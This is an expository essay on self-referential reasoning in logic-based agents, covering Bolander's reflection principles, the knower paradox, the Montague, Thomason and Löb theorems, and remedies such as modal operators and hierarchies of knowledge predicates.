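# Self-referential reasoning in agents: restricting self-reference or restricting the logic, and what each costs in introspection

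## How an agent represents its own knowledge

In logic-based artificial intelligence, a program stores what it takes to be true as sentences of a formal language and reasons by deriving further sentences from them. Researchers call such a program, or the robot it controls, an agent. For example, suppose an agent is driving a truck 3 metres high and reads a sign that vehicles over 2 metres high cannot pass through a tunnel. It uses the text of the sign and the height of the truck as premises in a formal proof that it needs another road.

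Self-reference arises when some of the agent's sentences are about its own knowledge. An agent that can state general facts about what it knows can usually also form the sentence "I do not know this sentence", and a few natural assumptions about knowledge then lead to a contradiction. One kind of remedy excludes such sentences from the agent's language or exempts them from those assumptions, while the other keeps the sentences and weakens the logic or the assumptions. Both limit what the agent can say or conclude about itself.

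### The knowledge base and the striped block

An agent's knowledge base is the set of sentences it holds. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Denmark, treats the knowledge base as a logical theory. Its axioms are the facts the agent has observed or received, and its rules of inference derive theorems from them. The agent knows φ if "I know φ", written Kφ, is among the theorems. This definition includes conclusions that the agent could derive but has not yet derived. Bolander calls these implicit knowledge and focuses on them because he wants to be sure that the agent can never reach certain conclusions, especially contradictions, however long it reasons.

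His running example is a robot in a world of toy blocks. The black block stands on the floor, the dotted block on the black one, and the white block on the floor. The robot's knowledge base holds three sentences:

- K On(black, floor)
- K On(dotted, black)
- K On(white, floor)

Now somebody puts a striped block into the room, without any change to the knowledge base, and a user asks the robot to put the striped block on top of the dotted one. The sensible thing is to ask where the striped block is. But a gap in the knowledge base is not yet a premise from which the robot can reason. It needs a sentence that records the gap, such as

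K¬K On(striped, white),

A robot can represent its own ignorance with sentences such as "I know that I do not know that the striped block is on the white block". From enough sentences of this kind, it can conclude that it lacks the information for the task and has to get it from somewhere.

This is the simplest form of introspection, in which the agent has knowledge about its own knowledge. In a later interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*, Bolander gives two further uses for introspection. An agent among other agents has to understand its own role to help them and keep out of their way, and an agent that learns deliberately has to recognise where its knowledge is insufficient.

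### Operator or predicate

So far K has appeared before sentences without any explanation of its grammar. Its grammar can be specified in two ways, and the choice determines how much the agent can state about itself.

K can be an operator, which attaches to a sentence to make a new one, as "not" does. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) uses a very bare version, which adds to the language, for every formula φ, a new atomic sentence that can be read as "I know φ". Most operator logics also define meaning using possible worlds, so that Kφ is true if φ holds in every state of affairs the agent cannot rule out. If the dotted block hides the white one from the robot's camera, the robot cannot rule out states with no white block behind the dotted one, so it does not know that the white block is there.

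K can also be a predicate, which expresses a property of sentences, as "is long" does. A predicate attaches to names, so the language needs a name for each of its own sentences, and arithmetic can provide them. In the coding that Bolander uses, each symbol has a number (the negation sign has 9, the left parenthesis 3), and the number of a string is the product of successive primes raised to the numbers of its symbols. The string "¬(" becomes 2⁹ × 3³, or 13,824. Every number splits into primes in only one way, so the number determines the string. The code of a sentence φ, written ⌜φ⌝, is the term that denotes φ's number, and K(⌜φ⌝) means that the agent knows φ. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) suggests that readers new to codes think of them as quotation marks. From here on, Kφ is short for K(⌜φ⌝).

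Whether K is a predicate or an operator determines where variables can appear. A variable x takes the place of a name, so Kx is grammatical when K is a predicate, just as "x is long" is. An operator must apply to a sentence, so if K is an operator, Kx is ungrammatical in the same way as "not seven". An operator language with quantifiers can still put a variable inside the sentence that K governs. For example, ∀x ¬K On(x, striped) means that there is no block the agent knows to be on the striped one, where x ranges over blocks. But x cannot range over the things the agent knows, so the agent cannot write "everything I know" or "something I know".

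Bolander has an example in which this matters. Two software agents, Bill and Sue, search the internet for information on cool jazz and report back to a third, Ole. From their reports Ole works out that Bill has been to every site that Sue has been to. He should be able to conclude

∀x(K_sue x → K_bill x),

An agent that represents knowledge with a predicate K can express "Bill knows everything Sue knows", and then send Sue off on another job and question only Bill. A subscript on K shows whose knowledge is meant; without one, K is the agent's own. A language that treats knowledge as an operator could add another operator for "knows at least as much as", but the next such notion would need yet another operator with its own axioms, whereas the predicate language defines all of them from K. More recent operator logics have the same gap. The languages in *Beyond knowing that* (2016) cannot fully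 build up "John knows what Mary knows about logic" from its parts.

The comparison holds for first-order languages, whose variables range over individual things, but a higher-order modal logic might let an operator language quantify over what an agent knows. Bolander mentions this possibility but doesn't explore it. Codes also make it more awkward for an agent to say that there is a particular block it knows to be on the striped one. The letter x in ⌜On(x, striped)⌝ is only part of a quoted string, so no quantifier outside the quotation can bind it, and the agent needs extra machinery to put the block's name into the quotation.

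Bolander represents knowledge with a predicate because this allows strong introspection, the ability to make general statements about one's own knowledge, such as "some of my beliefs are false."

### The principles of knowledge

An agent cannot reason about what it knows just by having K in its knowledge base. Suppose the robot holds K On(dotted, black) and K∀x∀y(On(x, y) → ¬On(y, x)), the knowledge that no two blocks are each on top of the other. We would expect it to know that the black block is not on the dotted one. Yet K¬On(black, dotted) does not follow by logic alone, because the ordinary rules of inference apply to whole sentences and not to the sentences inside K. The agent also needs general axioms about K. Bolander considers eight, and calls them reflection principles.

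| Principle | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Kφ → φ | If the agent knows φ, then φ is true. |
| A2 | K(Kφ → φ) | The agent knows that if it knows φ, then φ is true. |
| A3 | Kφ, for every theorem φ of basic arithmetic | The agent knows basic arithmetic, and the laws of logic along with it. |
| A4 | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | If the agent knows an implication and its premise, it knows the conclusion. |
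| A5 | ¬(Kφ ∧ K¬φ) | The agent never holds both φ and its negation. |
| A6 | Kφ → KKφ | If the agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ. |
| A7 | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | If the agent does not know φ, it knows that it does not know φ. |
| T | Kφ ↔ φ | The agent knows φ exactly when φ is true. |

Each row is a schema, a pattern that gives one axiom for every choice of φ (and ψ). A designer can adopt only some of these axioms, for example by assuming A1 only for sentences from a restricted class. "Basic arithmetic" means Robinson's Q, a weak theory of addition and multiplication on the whole numbers.

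With A3 and A4 the robot gets its conclusion in three steps:

| Line | Sentence | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| a | K On(dotted, black) | in the knowledge base |
| b | K∀x∀y(On(x, y) → ¬On(y, x)) | in the knowledge base |
| c | K(∀x∀y(On(x, y) → ¬On(y, x)) → (On(dotted, black) → ¬On(black, dotted))) | A3: the sentence inside K is a law of logic |
| d | K(On(dotted, black) → ¬On(black, dotted)) | A4, from c and b |
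| e | K¬On(black, dotted) | A4, from d and a |

A1 would not be a substitute here. With it, the robot could remove the K from lines a and b and derive ¬On(black, dotted), but it could not derive that it knows this.

A3 and A4 also expose the predicate to a common objection to the operator. On the possible-worlds account, an agent that knows φ knows everything logically equivalent to φ, which no person does. A bare predicate has no such consequence, since K can apply to any list of sentences. But if φ and ψ are logically equivalent, A3 gives K(φ → ψ), and A4 then leads from Kφ to Kψ. This is acceptable if K covers whatever the agent could in principle derive. With these principles in place, the predicate keeps its advantage in expressive power but no longer describes a more limited reasoner than the operator does.

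Which principles are right depends on whether K means knowledge or belief. A1 holds for knowledge but not for belief, because people can believe false things but cannot know them. A2 can also hold for belief, because it concerns what the agent thinks of its own beliefs, and an agent with some false beliefs may still take each of them to be true. Bolander accepts A1 to A7 as natural principles for knowledge and A2 to A7 for belief. For knowledge, A5 follows from A1, because if the agent knew both φ and ¬φ, both would be true. For belief, A5 is a separate requirement that the agent not believe both.

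A6 and A7 together make up perfect introspection. If the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it, and if it does not believe something, it believes that it does not. It may still be ignorant of much in the world. Perfect introspection differs from strong introspection in that it applies to each belief separately and needs no quantifier over beliefs. An agent with a plain operator can therefore have perfect introspection and still be unable to form the thought that some of its beliefs are false.

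A7 is the least secure of the seven when K means knowledge. Someone who wrongly thinks he knows that the shop is open does not know it, and does not know that he does not know it. A7 is also not enough to make the robot ask its question about the striped block. It leads from ¬K On(striped, white) to K¬K On(striped, white), but the robot must already have ¬K On(striped, white), which does not follow merely from lacking the information. A procedure has to search the knowledge base and add the result as a new sentence. In predicate logic, a search for a nonexistent proof may never end, so in practice it needs a limit.

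T fits neither knowledge nor belief, unless the agent is meant to know every truth. It is the principle the logician Alfred Tarski used to characterise truth, with K read as "is true". It is also the strongest of the eight principles, because A1 is one half of it and the rest can be derived from it. Several combinations of the other principles are inconsistent in a language with codes, even though each principle looks harmless on its own.

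### Six test sentences

How much a remedy costs depends on which sentences about itself the agent can still state and use. Six will serve as the test, with K for knowledge and B for belief:

| | Sentence | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | I do not know that the striped block is on the white block. | ¬K On(striped, white) |
| (2) | I know nothing about the striped block. | ∀x(About(x, striped) → ¬Kx) |
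| (3) | Some of my beliefs are false. | ∃x(Bx ∧ ¬True(x)) |
| (4) | I have no contradictory beliefs. | ∀x∀y(Neg(x, y) → ¬(Bx ∧ By)) |
| (5) | Everything I know is true. | Kφ → φ for each φ; as one sentence, ∀x(Kx → True(x)) |
| (6) | I do not know this sentence. | a sentence σ for which σ ↔ ¬K⌜σ⌝ is provable |

An agent that holds one of these has it inside a further K or B, as in K¬K On(striped, white).

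The operator handles only sentence (1) without loss. In (2), About(x, striped) means that x is the code of a sentence in which the name "striped" occurs, and in (4), Neg(x, y) means that y is the code of the negation of x. Neither needs a new symbol in the language, because a computer can check both relations and basic arithmetic has a formula for every relation a computer can check.

The formula given for (2) has a flaw that is easy to miss. It contains the name "striped", and so by its own standard it is a sentence about the striped block. Suppose the agent knows it. By A1 it is true, hence the agent knows no sentence about the striped block, hence it does not know this one. Bolander repairs the formula by narrowing what it denies:

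∀x(About(x, striped) ∧ Obj(x) ∧ Lit(x) → ¬Kx).

Obj(x) restricts x to sentences without K, which excludes the formula itself. Lit(x) restricts x to simple statements and their negations. Without the second restriction, the agent would deny knowing that the striped block either is or is not on the floor, which it does know by A3. The repaired version amounts to "I know no plain fact about the striped block", which is all the agent needs.

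Sentences (3) and (5) need a predicate True, because one cannot write "for all x, if Kx then x" when x is a name and the clause after "then" has to be a sentence. As a schema, (5) is A1, with one axiom for each φ, and (4) has a similar counterpart in A5. In both cases an agent can have every instance and still lack the general statement. Sentence (3) has no schematic version, because the agent cannot say which belief is false. It is also odd to combine (3) with A2, since an agent that has both is like an author who stands by every page of her book but writes in the preface that it surely contains mistakes.

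The list includes the knower sentence (6), which few people would want a robot to spend time on, because the language needed to state the useful sentences also contains it. Any language with basic arithmetic, codes for its own sentences and a predicate K contains a sentence σ of this kind.

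## How self-reference makes the agent inconsistent

The knower sentence leads to a contradiction by a short argument. Let S be the sentence "Mr X does not know S", and suppose that Mr X knows S. Nobody can know a falsehood, so S is true. But if S is true, Mr X does not know it, which contradicts the supposition. So Mr X does not know S.

So far the result is odd but not inconsistent. S is the sentence "Mr X does not know S", so the argument has also shown that S is true. Mr X can therefore express a truth that he can never know, although his neighbour Mr Y can easily know it. Bolander compares this with the logician Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, according to which, roughly, formal arithmetic can express a true sentence that it cannot prove.

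Mr X can also follow this argument. If he does, he has proved S and therefore knows S, which contradicts the proof that he does not know it.

The logicians David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this paradox of the knower in 1960. It is closely related to the surprise test puzzle, in which a teacher announces a test for one day next week and adds that the pupils will not know the day beforehand. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test Paradox* (2014) treats the knower as the surprise test with zero days, where the announcement contains only a claim about what the pupils know of that same announcement.

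The knower needs a second step to reach a contradiction because a sentence can be true without anybody knowing it. The older liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", is contradictory without that step, since it is true if and only if it is not true. In the extra step the agent reasons about itself, which is what a designer wants an introspective agent to be able to do. An agent that reasons in classical logic cannot confine the contradiction to one part of its knowledge base, because every sentence follows from a contradiction. The agent in the truck could therefore derive both that it fits through the tunnel and that it does not.

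### Self-reference without the word "this"

Leaving the phrase "this sentence" out of the agent's language would not help, because the agent can form self-referential sentences without it. First-order logic has no such phrase anyway.

One way for a sentence to refer to itself is by description. Let φ be the sentence ∀x(Dx → ¬Kx), "I know no sentence that has the property D", and suppose that φ is the only sentence with that property. Then φ amounts to the claim that the agent does not know φ. Bolander sees no reason why an agent should lack such a predicate, since D only picks out one sentence. D could even be an ordinary predicate, such as "x is on the wall of the room", if the only sentence on the wall is "I know no sentence on the wall".

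The diagonal lemma achieves the same in any language with basic arithmetic and codes, whatever is on the walls. For every formula γ(x) whose only free variable is x, there is a sentence β such that basic arithmetic proves

β ↔ γ(⌜β⌝).

The idea behind the proof has an English version, adapted here from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Take a phrase and put its own quotation in front of it:

"makes a sentence I do not know when it follows its own quotation" makes a sentence I do not know when it follows its own quotation.

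This describes a certain string of words, namely the phrase preceded by its quotation, and that string is the whole sentence. In arithmetic, codes take the place of quotations. Let d be the function that takes the code of a formula φ(x) to the code of φ(⌜φ(x)⌝), the formula applied to its own code. A computer can calculate d, so basic arithmetic has a formula Diag(x, y) for "y is d(x)". Two definitions are enough for the construction:

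- α(x) is the formula ∀y(Diag(x, y) → γ(y)), or "the result of applying x to its own code has the property γ".
- β is the sentence α(⌜α⌝), which is ∀y(Diag(⌜α⌝, y) → γ(y)).

We get β by applying α to its own code, so d(⌜α⌝) is the code of β, and arithmetic proves Diag(⌜α⌝, ⌜β⌝). Suppose β holds. Since β applies to every y, we can take y to be ⌜β⌝, and γ(⌜β⌝) follows. Conversely, suppose γ(⌜β⌝) holds, and let y be any number for which Diag(⌜α⌝, y). Arithmetic proves that d has only one value for ⌜α⌝, so y is ⌜β⌝, and therefore γ(y). Since y was arbitrary, β holds.

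Strictly speaking, β does not refer to itself. It contains the code of α, and it is provably equivalent to a statement about its own code. In a proof the equivalence does all the work that self-reference would do. With ¬Kx as γ(x), the lemma gives the knower sentence,

β ↔ ¬Kβ,

which is test sentence (6) with β in place of σ.

### The same argument twice

The existence of β does no harm until the agent has principles that apply to it. Montague proved in 1963 that basic arithmetic together with A1 to A4 is inconsistent. His theorem and the earlier one with Kaplan both rely on the diagonal lemma, as *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) notes. In Bolander's version of the proof the agent goes through one argument twice, once about the world and once about its own knowledge:

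| Line | About the world | Ground | About its knowledge | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β → ¬Kβ | diagonal lemma | K(β → ¬Kβ) | A3 |
| 2 | Kβ → β | A1 | K(Kβ → β) | A2 |
| 3 | ¬Kβ | logic, from 1 and 2 | K¬Kβ | A3 and A4, from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | ¬Kβ → β | diagonal lemma | K(¬Kβ → β) | A3 |
| 5 | β | logic, from 3 and 4 | Kβ | A4, from 3 and 4 |

The argument about the world is the same as the one about Mr X. If the agent knew β, then β would be true by line 2, and so by line 1 the agent would not know it. Since knowing β implies not knowing β, it follows in classical logic that the agent does not know β, which is line 3. Line 4 is the other half of the equivalence, and β follows from lines 3 and 4.

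The argument about the agent's knowledge has a K in front of every line. A3 supplies it for lines 1 and 4, because both are theorems of basic arithmetic. (They contain K, but arithmetic has no axioms about K and treats it like any other predicate.) A1 is not a theorem of arithmetic, so A3 does not cover line 2, and the agent needs A2. To get to line 3, it starts from a law of logic,

(Kβ → β) → ((β → ¬Kβ) → ¬Kβ),

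which it knows by A3. A4 and line 2 lead from there to K((β → ¬Kβ) → ¬Kβ), and A4 and line 1 lead on to K¬Kβ. One more use of A4, with line 4, gives Kβ. This corresponds to Mr X following the argument himself. The agent has now derived ¬Kβ in line 3 of the first argument and Kβ in line 5 of the second.

The contradiction requires both arguments, because it needs an agent that accepts only truths and also reasons from the assumption that it does. An agent that knows nothing satisfies A1, since Kφ is then false for every φ. An agent that accepts every sentence satisfies A2, A3 and A4.

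Montague used a more complicated sentence than β because his counterpart of A3 covers only the axioms of logic and arithmetic, not all their theorems. Many later presentations are shorter and use A1 with a rule called necessitation, which allows the step from any theorem φ to Kφ. The argument about the world proves β, and the rule then gives Kβ, which contradicts line 3.

In *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic*, Alexander and Pedersen (2023) point out that the short version relies on an unstated assumption. If A1 is an axiom, then necessitation applies to it and gives A2, without anybody having chosen A2. To isolate this assumption, they leave out arithmetic and add the axiom p ↔ K¬p to a propositional language, for one atomic sentence p. This sentence then means "I know this sentence to be false." They also require that whenever φ is an axiom, Kφ is one too. Now p implies K¬p,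 and K¬p implies ¬p by A1, so p implies its own negation and ¬p is a theorem. The agent therefore knows ¬p, so p is true by the equivalence, which contradicts ¬p.

Alexander and Pedersen then keep A1 but exempt it from the requirement, so A2 is no longer available. They prove that the resulting theory is consistent, even with A6 added. Everything their agent knows is true, but the agent does not know this. They present this as one possible solution, but it does not fit possible-worlds semantics, where necessitation always holds and accepting A1 therefore means accepting A2.

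### Truth, belief and perfect introspection

Montague's theorem generalises Tarski's older theorem that basic arithmetic with T is inconsistent. T has the instance Kβ ↔ β, which together with β ↔ ¬Kβ gives the contradiction Kβ ↔ ¬Kβ.

If K means "is true", the theorem rules out a truth predicate that satisfies T for every sentence of its own language. Test sentences (3), "Some of my beliefs are false", and (5), "Everything I know is true", both contain the predicate True, so they are problematic even before the agent adopts any principle about knowledge or belief. If K means knowledge, the theorem rules out an agent that knows all truths and nothing else, but few people had hoped to build such an agent.

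Bolander (2005), in *Self-reference and Logic*, argues that an agent can nevertheless easily arrive at T. An agent whose beliefs about itself are all correct believes "I believe φ" exactly when it believes φ. If it also believes that its introspection is correct, then it holds Kφ ↔ φ for every φ, which is T. This seems too quick, because an agent that trusts its introspection believes that it can tell which sentences are in its knowledge base, which is weaker than believing that those sentences are exactly the true ones. The argument works for an agent that doesn't distinguish between what it believes and what is true.

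His other observation does not depend on that step. T alone, without arithmetic, is consistent. Adding certain quite weak axioms makes it inconsistent, and an agent's axioms change with what it observes. An agent with T could therefore be consistent one day and inconsistent the next because something in its surroundings changed, such as somebody writing a sentence on a wall.

The paradox also arises for belief, even though A1 fails for belief. The logician Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that A2 to A6 alone are inconsistent with basic arithmetic. The part of Montague's proof about the agent's knowledge never uses A1, so lines 3 and 5 still hold. If K means belief, the agent believes β and also believes that it does not believe β. By A6, it believes that it believes β. Both KKβ and K¬Kβ then hold, which A5 forbids.

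Dropping A5 would remove the contradiction from the theory, but the agent would still believe both Kβ and ¬Kβ. Every sentence follows from those two, so by A3 and A4 the agent would believe every sentence.

Bolander's own theorem goes a step further and removes A2 as well. The remaining agent makes no claim that its beliefs are true. It believes basic arithmetic (A3), draws conclusions from what it believes (A4), never believes both a sentence and its negation (A5), and has perfect introspection (A6 and A7). This too is inconsistent:

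| Line | Sentence | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kβ → K¬Kβ | A3 and A4, from β → ¬Kβ |
| 2 | Kβ → KKβ | A6 |
| 3 | ¬Kβ | A5, from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | K¬Kβ | A7, from 3 |
| 5 | K¬Kβ → Kβ | A3 and A4, from ¬Kβ → β |
| 6 | Kβ | logic, from 4 and 5 |

β is equivalent to the statement that the agent does not believe β. If the agent believed β, it would therefore believe that it does not believe β, and by A6 it would also believe that it does. A5 rules out holding both beliefs, so the agent does not believe β. By A7, the agent believes that it does not believe β. But that is equivalent to β, so the agent also believes β, which is a contradiction.

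An agent with a predicate for belief cannot have perfect introspection for all sentences unless it gives up A3, A4 or A5, even though perfect introspection looks like a modest requirement. The contradiction takes fewer steps to derive for knowledge, because A1 gives ¬Kβ directly, as in line 3 of Montague's argument about the world, and lines 4 to 6 above then follow without A5 or A6. A1, A3, A4 and A7 are therefore inconsistent on their own, which is one more reason to distrust A7 when K means knowledge.

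### Self-reference that nobody intended

Even a robot that moves blocks and never has occasion to think about β can become inconsistent through test sentence (2), "I know nothing about the striped block". The unrepaired form of this sentence, φ, is itself about the striped block, so Kφ implies ¬Kφ by A1. A knowledge base that contains Kφ is therefore inconsistent. The proof uses only one instance of A1 and does not need A2 to A7 or the diagonal lemma.

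The robot could add Kφ to its knowledge base by searching for sentences that mention the striped block, finding none, and recording the result. The result is correct until the robot stores it, because the stored sentence itself mentions the striped block. Bolander compares this to saying "I know only two things about Malaysia", which would seem to be a third thing that the speaker knows about Malaysia.

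This case is milder than the knower paradox in one respect, because the contradiction arises only if the agent adopts Kφ, whereas in the four theorems it follows from the principles themselves. Since Kφ implies its own negation, an agent with A1 that has not adopted Kφ can prove ¬Kφ. The repair is also easy once the designer notices the problem, but φ looks like any other useful sentence.

General statements are especially prone to self-reference, as Bolander explains in a 2005 essay. A language has reflection if it can refer to everything in it that refers to something. A statement is universal if it refers to everything in its domain. In a language with reflection, a universal statement is in its own domain, so it refers to itself. Strong introspection combines the two, because codes provide reflection and "for all x" provides universality. When an agent says "I have no contradictory beliefs",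 the statement covers all its beliefs, including this one.

Much self-reference of this kind is harmless. "This sentence is true" leads to no contradiction whether we take it as true or false. According to the essay, self-reference can be vicious only if it involves negation or something equivalent, as "I do not know" does. Removing all self-reference would therefore also remove much that is harmless.

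### Löb's theorem and self-trust

The "something equivalent" can be an "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Curry's paradox with the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then, as it says, if it is true, Santa Claus exists. Since we have supposed that it is true, it follows that Santa Claus exists. We have therefore shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is what the sentence says, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists.

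The same reasoning about proof instead of truth yields a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. So far K has been a new symbol, and a designer has chosen principles for it. Now let the agent's knowledge base contain Peano arithmetic, which extends basic arithmetic with mathematical induction, and let Pφ be the statement that there is a proof of φ from the axioms of that same knowledge base. A computer can check whether something is a proof, so Pφ is a statement of arithmetic and needs no new symbol. Nobody has to assume anything about P either, because the following can be shown to hold:

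- L1: if φ is a theorem, then Pφ is a theorem.
- L2: P(φ → ψ) → (Pφ → Pψ) is a theorem.
- L3: Pφ → PPφ is a theorem.

L2 and L3 are A4 and A6 with P in place of K. The list has no counterpart of A1, which would be Pφ → φ. By Löb's theorem, if Pφ → φ is a theorem, then so is φ.

For the proof, we apply the diagonal lemma to the formula Px → φ. This gives a sentence λ that amounts to "If there is a proof of this sentence, then φ."

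| Line | Sentence | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ ↔ (Pλ → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | P(λ → (Pλ → φ)) | L1, from 1 |
| 3 | Pλ → (PPλ → Pφ) | L2 twice, from 2 |
| 4 | Pλ → PPλ | L3 |
| 5 | Pλ → Pφ | logic, from 3 and 4 |
| 6 | Pφ → φ | the assumption of the theorem |
| 7 | Pλ → φ | logic, from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | λ | logic, from 1 and 7 |
| 9 | Pλ | L1, from 8 |
| 10 | φ | logic, from 7 and 9 |

Lines 1 to 5 hold for any φ and show that if λ is provable, so is φ. By the assumption in line 6, if φ is provable, then φ is true. Together these give line 7, that if λ is provable, then φ is true. This is exactly what λ states, and the rest follows as in the Santa Claus example.

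The agent can therefore prove "if I can prove φ, then φ" only when it can also prove φ. When φ is 0 = 1, which arithmetic refutes, P(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to "there is no proof of 0 = 1", which means the knowledge base is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a knowledge base that proves this also proves 0 = 1. So no consistent knowledge base of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

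This affects self-trust, which is an agent's acceptance within its own reasoning that what it proves or believes is true. Suppose the truck's designer wants the agent to rely on its own proofs and adds the axiom "If I can prove that the truck fits through the tunnel, then it fits." Most people would accept this about any reasoner whose proofs they trust. But if "prove" includes proofs that use this axiom, the agent can now prove that the truck fits without reading the sign or measuring anything. If the designer adds such an axiom for every statement φ, the agent can prove every statement.

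If the agent's other axioms are all true, the designer can safely add an axiom saying that whatever follows from them is true. The agent then trusts reasoning from the old axioms, but it has no corresponding axiom for reasoning that uses the new one. Adding another axiom to cover that reasoning leaves the same gap for reasoning that uses the latest axiom. An agent has the same problem when it must trust a successor with the same axioms.

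The inconsistency in Thomason's theorem has the same source, since A2 is the agent's belief that its beliefs are true. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) concludes from the paradox of the knower that, at least when K is a predicate, believing in one's own soundness leads to inconsistency even without the assumption that one is sound. It also describes a way to accommodate this result, based on a distinction Gödel drew in a lecture between objective and subjective knowledge. A mathematician may become convinced that everything mathematics proves is true, by an argument from outside mathematics, perhaps an empirical one. She can then accept Kφ → φ, where K stands for mathematical proof, and still reject K(Kφ → φ), the claim that mathematics can prove this principle. An artificial agent could likewise have A1 in its knowledge base without A2. It would reason with A1 but could not count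 A1 among the things it knows.

### Which assumption to give up

Montague's proof assumes that the language contains β, that the principles apply to β, that the logic is classical, and that the principles hold in their full form. A designer can give up any of these.

Treating knowledge as an operator in a language that has no names for its own sentences leaves no sentence like β, so line 1 of the proof is missing.

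The designer can also keep β in the language but not apply the principles to it. For example, if A1 has no instance for β, the argument keeps line 1 but loses line 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that we can say exactly which sentences are normal and which are pathological, but there may still be sensible classes of sentences for which the principles are safe.

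Changing the logic affects line 3. Knowing β implies not knowing β, so in classical logic, where Kβ must be either true or false, it follows that the agent does not know β. This does not follow in a logic where Kβ can lack a truth value. In another kind of logic, Kβ and ¬Kβ can both hold, but a contradiction does not imply every sentence.

Finally, the designer can keep β and classical logic but drop one of the principles for all sentences, as Alexander and Pedersen do with A2. The designer can also weaken a principle instead of dropping it, for example by replacing the two-way T with the one-way conditionals Kφ → φ and Kφ → KKφ.

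Researchers classify these remedies in different ways, and Bolander's own classification varies between his writings. In the introduction to his thesis, he gives two kinds of remedy: removing self-referential sentences from the language, and weakening the logic so that they do no harm. He also gives two in his 2005 essay, but there he counts withholding a principle from the problematic sentences as "cutting away" those sentences, and he groups weakening the form of a principle with changing the logic. In a 2014 interview with MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he names three: a non-classical logic, a restriction on the axioms or on where they apply, and a modal operator. By then he preferred the operator, although in his thesis he had mainly pursued restrictions on where the axioms apply.

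Withholding's position differs between the lists because it falls between the two original kinds. Like a restriction on the language, it singles out certain sentences, but it doesn't remove them. The agent can still write down all six test sentences, but for some of them it may have no principle that lets it infer the sentence from the claim that it knows the sentence.

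## Languages in which self-reference cannot be stated

The strictest remedy gives the agent a language in which no sentence can be about itself. One way is to use modal logic, which treats K as an operator, so K never applies to the name of a sentence. The other is to use a hierarchy of languages, which keeps K as a predicate but splits it into numbered predicates that each apply only to sentences lower in the hierarchy.

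### Modal logic

In a propositional modal language, every sentence is either atomic, such as On(striped, white), or built from atomic sentences with "not", "and", "if" and K. Kφ is one symbol longer than φ, so no sentence can contain K applied to that same sentence.

The knower argument gets its sentence β by applying the diagonal lemma to the formula ¬Kx. In a modal language ¬Kx is ungrammatical, so the lemma cannot be applied to it. Adding arithmetic and codes for sentences would not change this. The lemma would then apply to formulas such as "x is even", giving a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own code is even, but no formula would express "x is the code of a sentence I do not know".

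An equivalence like the knower's can still be true by accident. Let p be On(striped, white), and suppose that p is true but the robot does not know it. Then p and ¬Kp are both true, so p ↔ ¬Kp is true. The first half of Montague's proof, the argument about the world, works with p in place of β. It correctly concludes that the striped block is on the white one and that the robot does not know this. The last step of the second half needs the premise K(¬Kp → p). A3 supplied the corresponding premise for β because arithmetic proves the equivalence. But the robot does not know that ¬Kp → p, because for all it knows the block is on the floor, in which case ¬Kp → p is false.

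A model with two possible worlds shows that A1 to A7 are consistent together when K is an operator. The striped block is on the white block in one world and on the floor in the other. The robot cannot tell which world it is in, so Kφ is true in either world if φ is true in both.

| Principle | Why it holds in both worlds |
|---|---|
| A1 | If φ is true in both worlds, it is true in the one the robot is in. |
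| A2 | A1 holds in both worlds, so the robot knows it. |
| A3 | Logic and arithmetic are the same in both worlds. |
| A4 | If φ → ψ and φ are true in both worlds, so is ψ. |
| A5 | φ and ¬φ are never true in the same world. |
| A6 | If φ is true in both worlds, then so is Kφ, and hence KKφ. |
| A7 | If φ is false in one of the worlds, then Kφ is false in both, and hence K¬Kφ is true. |

All seven principles are true together, so no contradiction follows from them. The robot also knows test sentence (1), because K On(striped, white) is false in both worlds. Even T is consistent for an operator, because in a model with only one world, Kφ always has the same truth value as φ.

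### Numbered predicates

Tarski resolved the liar paradox with a hierarchy of languages, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the same idea applies to knowledge. The lowest language, L₀, describes the world and contains no knowledge predicate. The predicate K₀ holds only of sentences of L₀. Adding K₀ to L₀ gives the language L₁, and K₁ holds only of sentences of L₁, which include those of L₀. The construction continues without end. The robot's K¬K On(striped, white) becomes K₁¬K₀ On(striped, white).

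A strict grammar could forbid K₀ in front of the code of any sentence outside L₀. But codes are numbers, and variables range over all of them, so it is simpler to let K₀ be false of such codes. The diagonal lemma then still applies to ¬K₀x and gives a sentence β with β ↔ ¬K₀β. This β contains K₀, so it belongs to L₁ and K₀β is false. With the levels marked, Montague's proof looks like this:

| Line | About the world | About the agent's knowledge |
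|---|---|---|
| 1 | β → ¬K₀β | K₁(β → ¬K₀β) |
| 2 | K₀β → β | K₁(K₀β → β) |
| 3 | ¬K₀β | K₁¬K₀β |
| 4 | ¬K₀β → β | K₁(¬K₀β → β) |
| 5 | β | K₁β |

Every line holds, but the proof no longer ends in a contradiction. The agent knows₁ β but does not know₀ it, much as Mr Y can know the sentence that Mr X cannot. Applying the lemma to ¬K₁x only produces a sentence of L₂, which the agent can know₂.

The levels also repair test sentence (2), "I know nothing about the striped block". With K₀ in place of K, it becomes a sentence of L₁ about which sentences of L₀ the agent knows, so it does not apply to itself. Bolander's repaired formula also avoids applying to itself, by restricting x to sentences without K.

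Under this restriction, the agent can never make a statement about all its knowledge at once. "Everything I know₀ is true" belongs to a higher level and does not cover knowledge at that level. The agent can add "Everything I know₁ is true", but this again leaves out the level at which the agent knows it. A sentence about all levels would itself need a level, which it could not cover.

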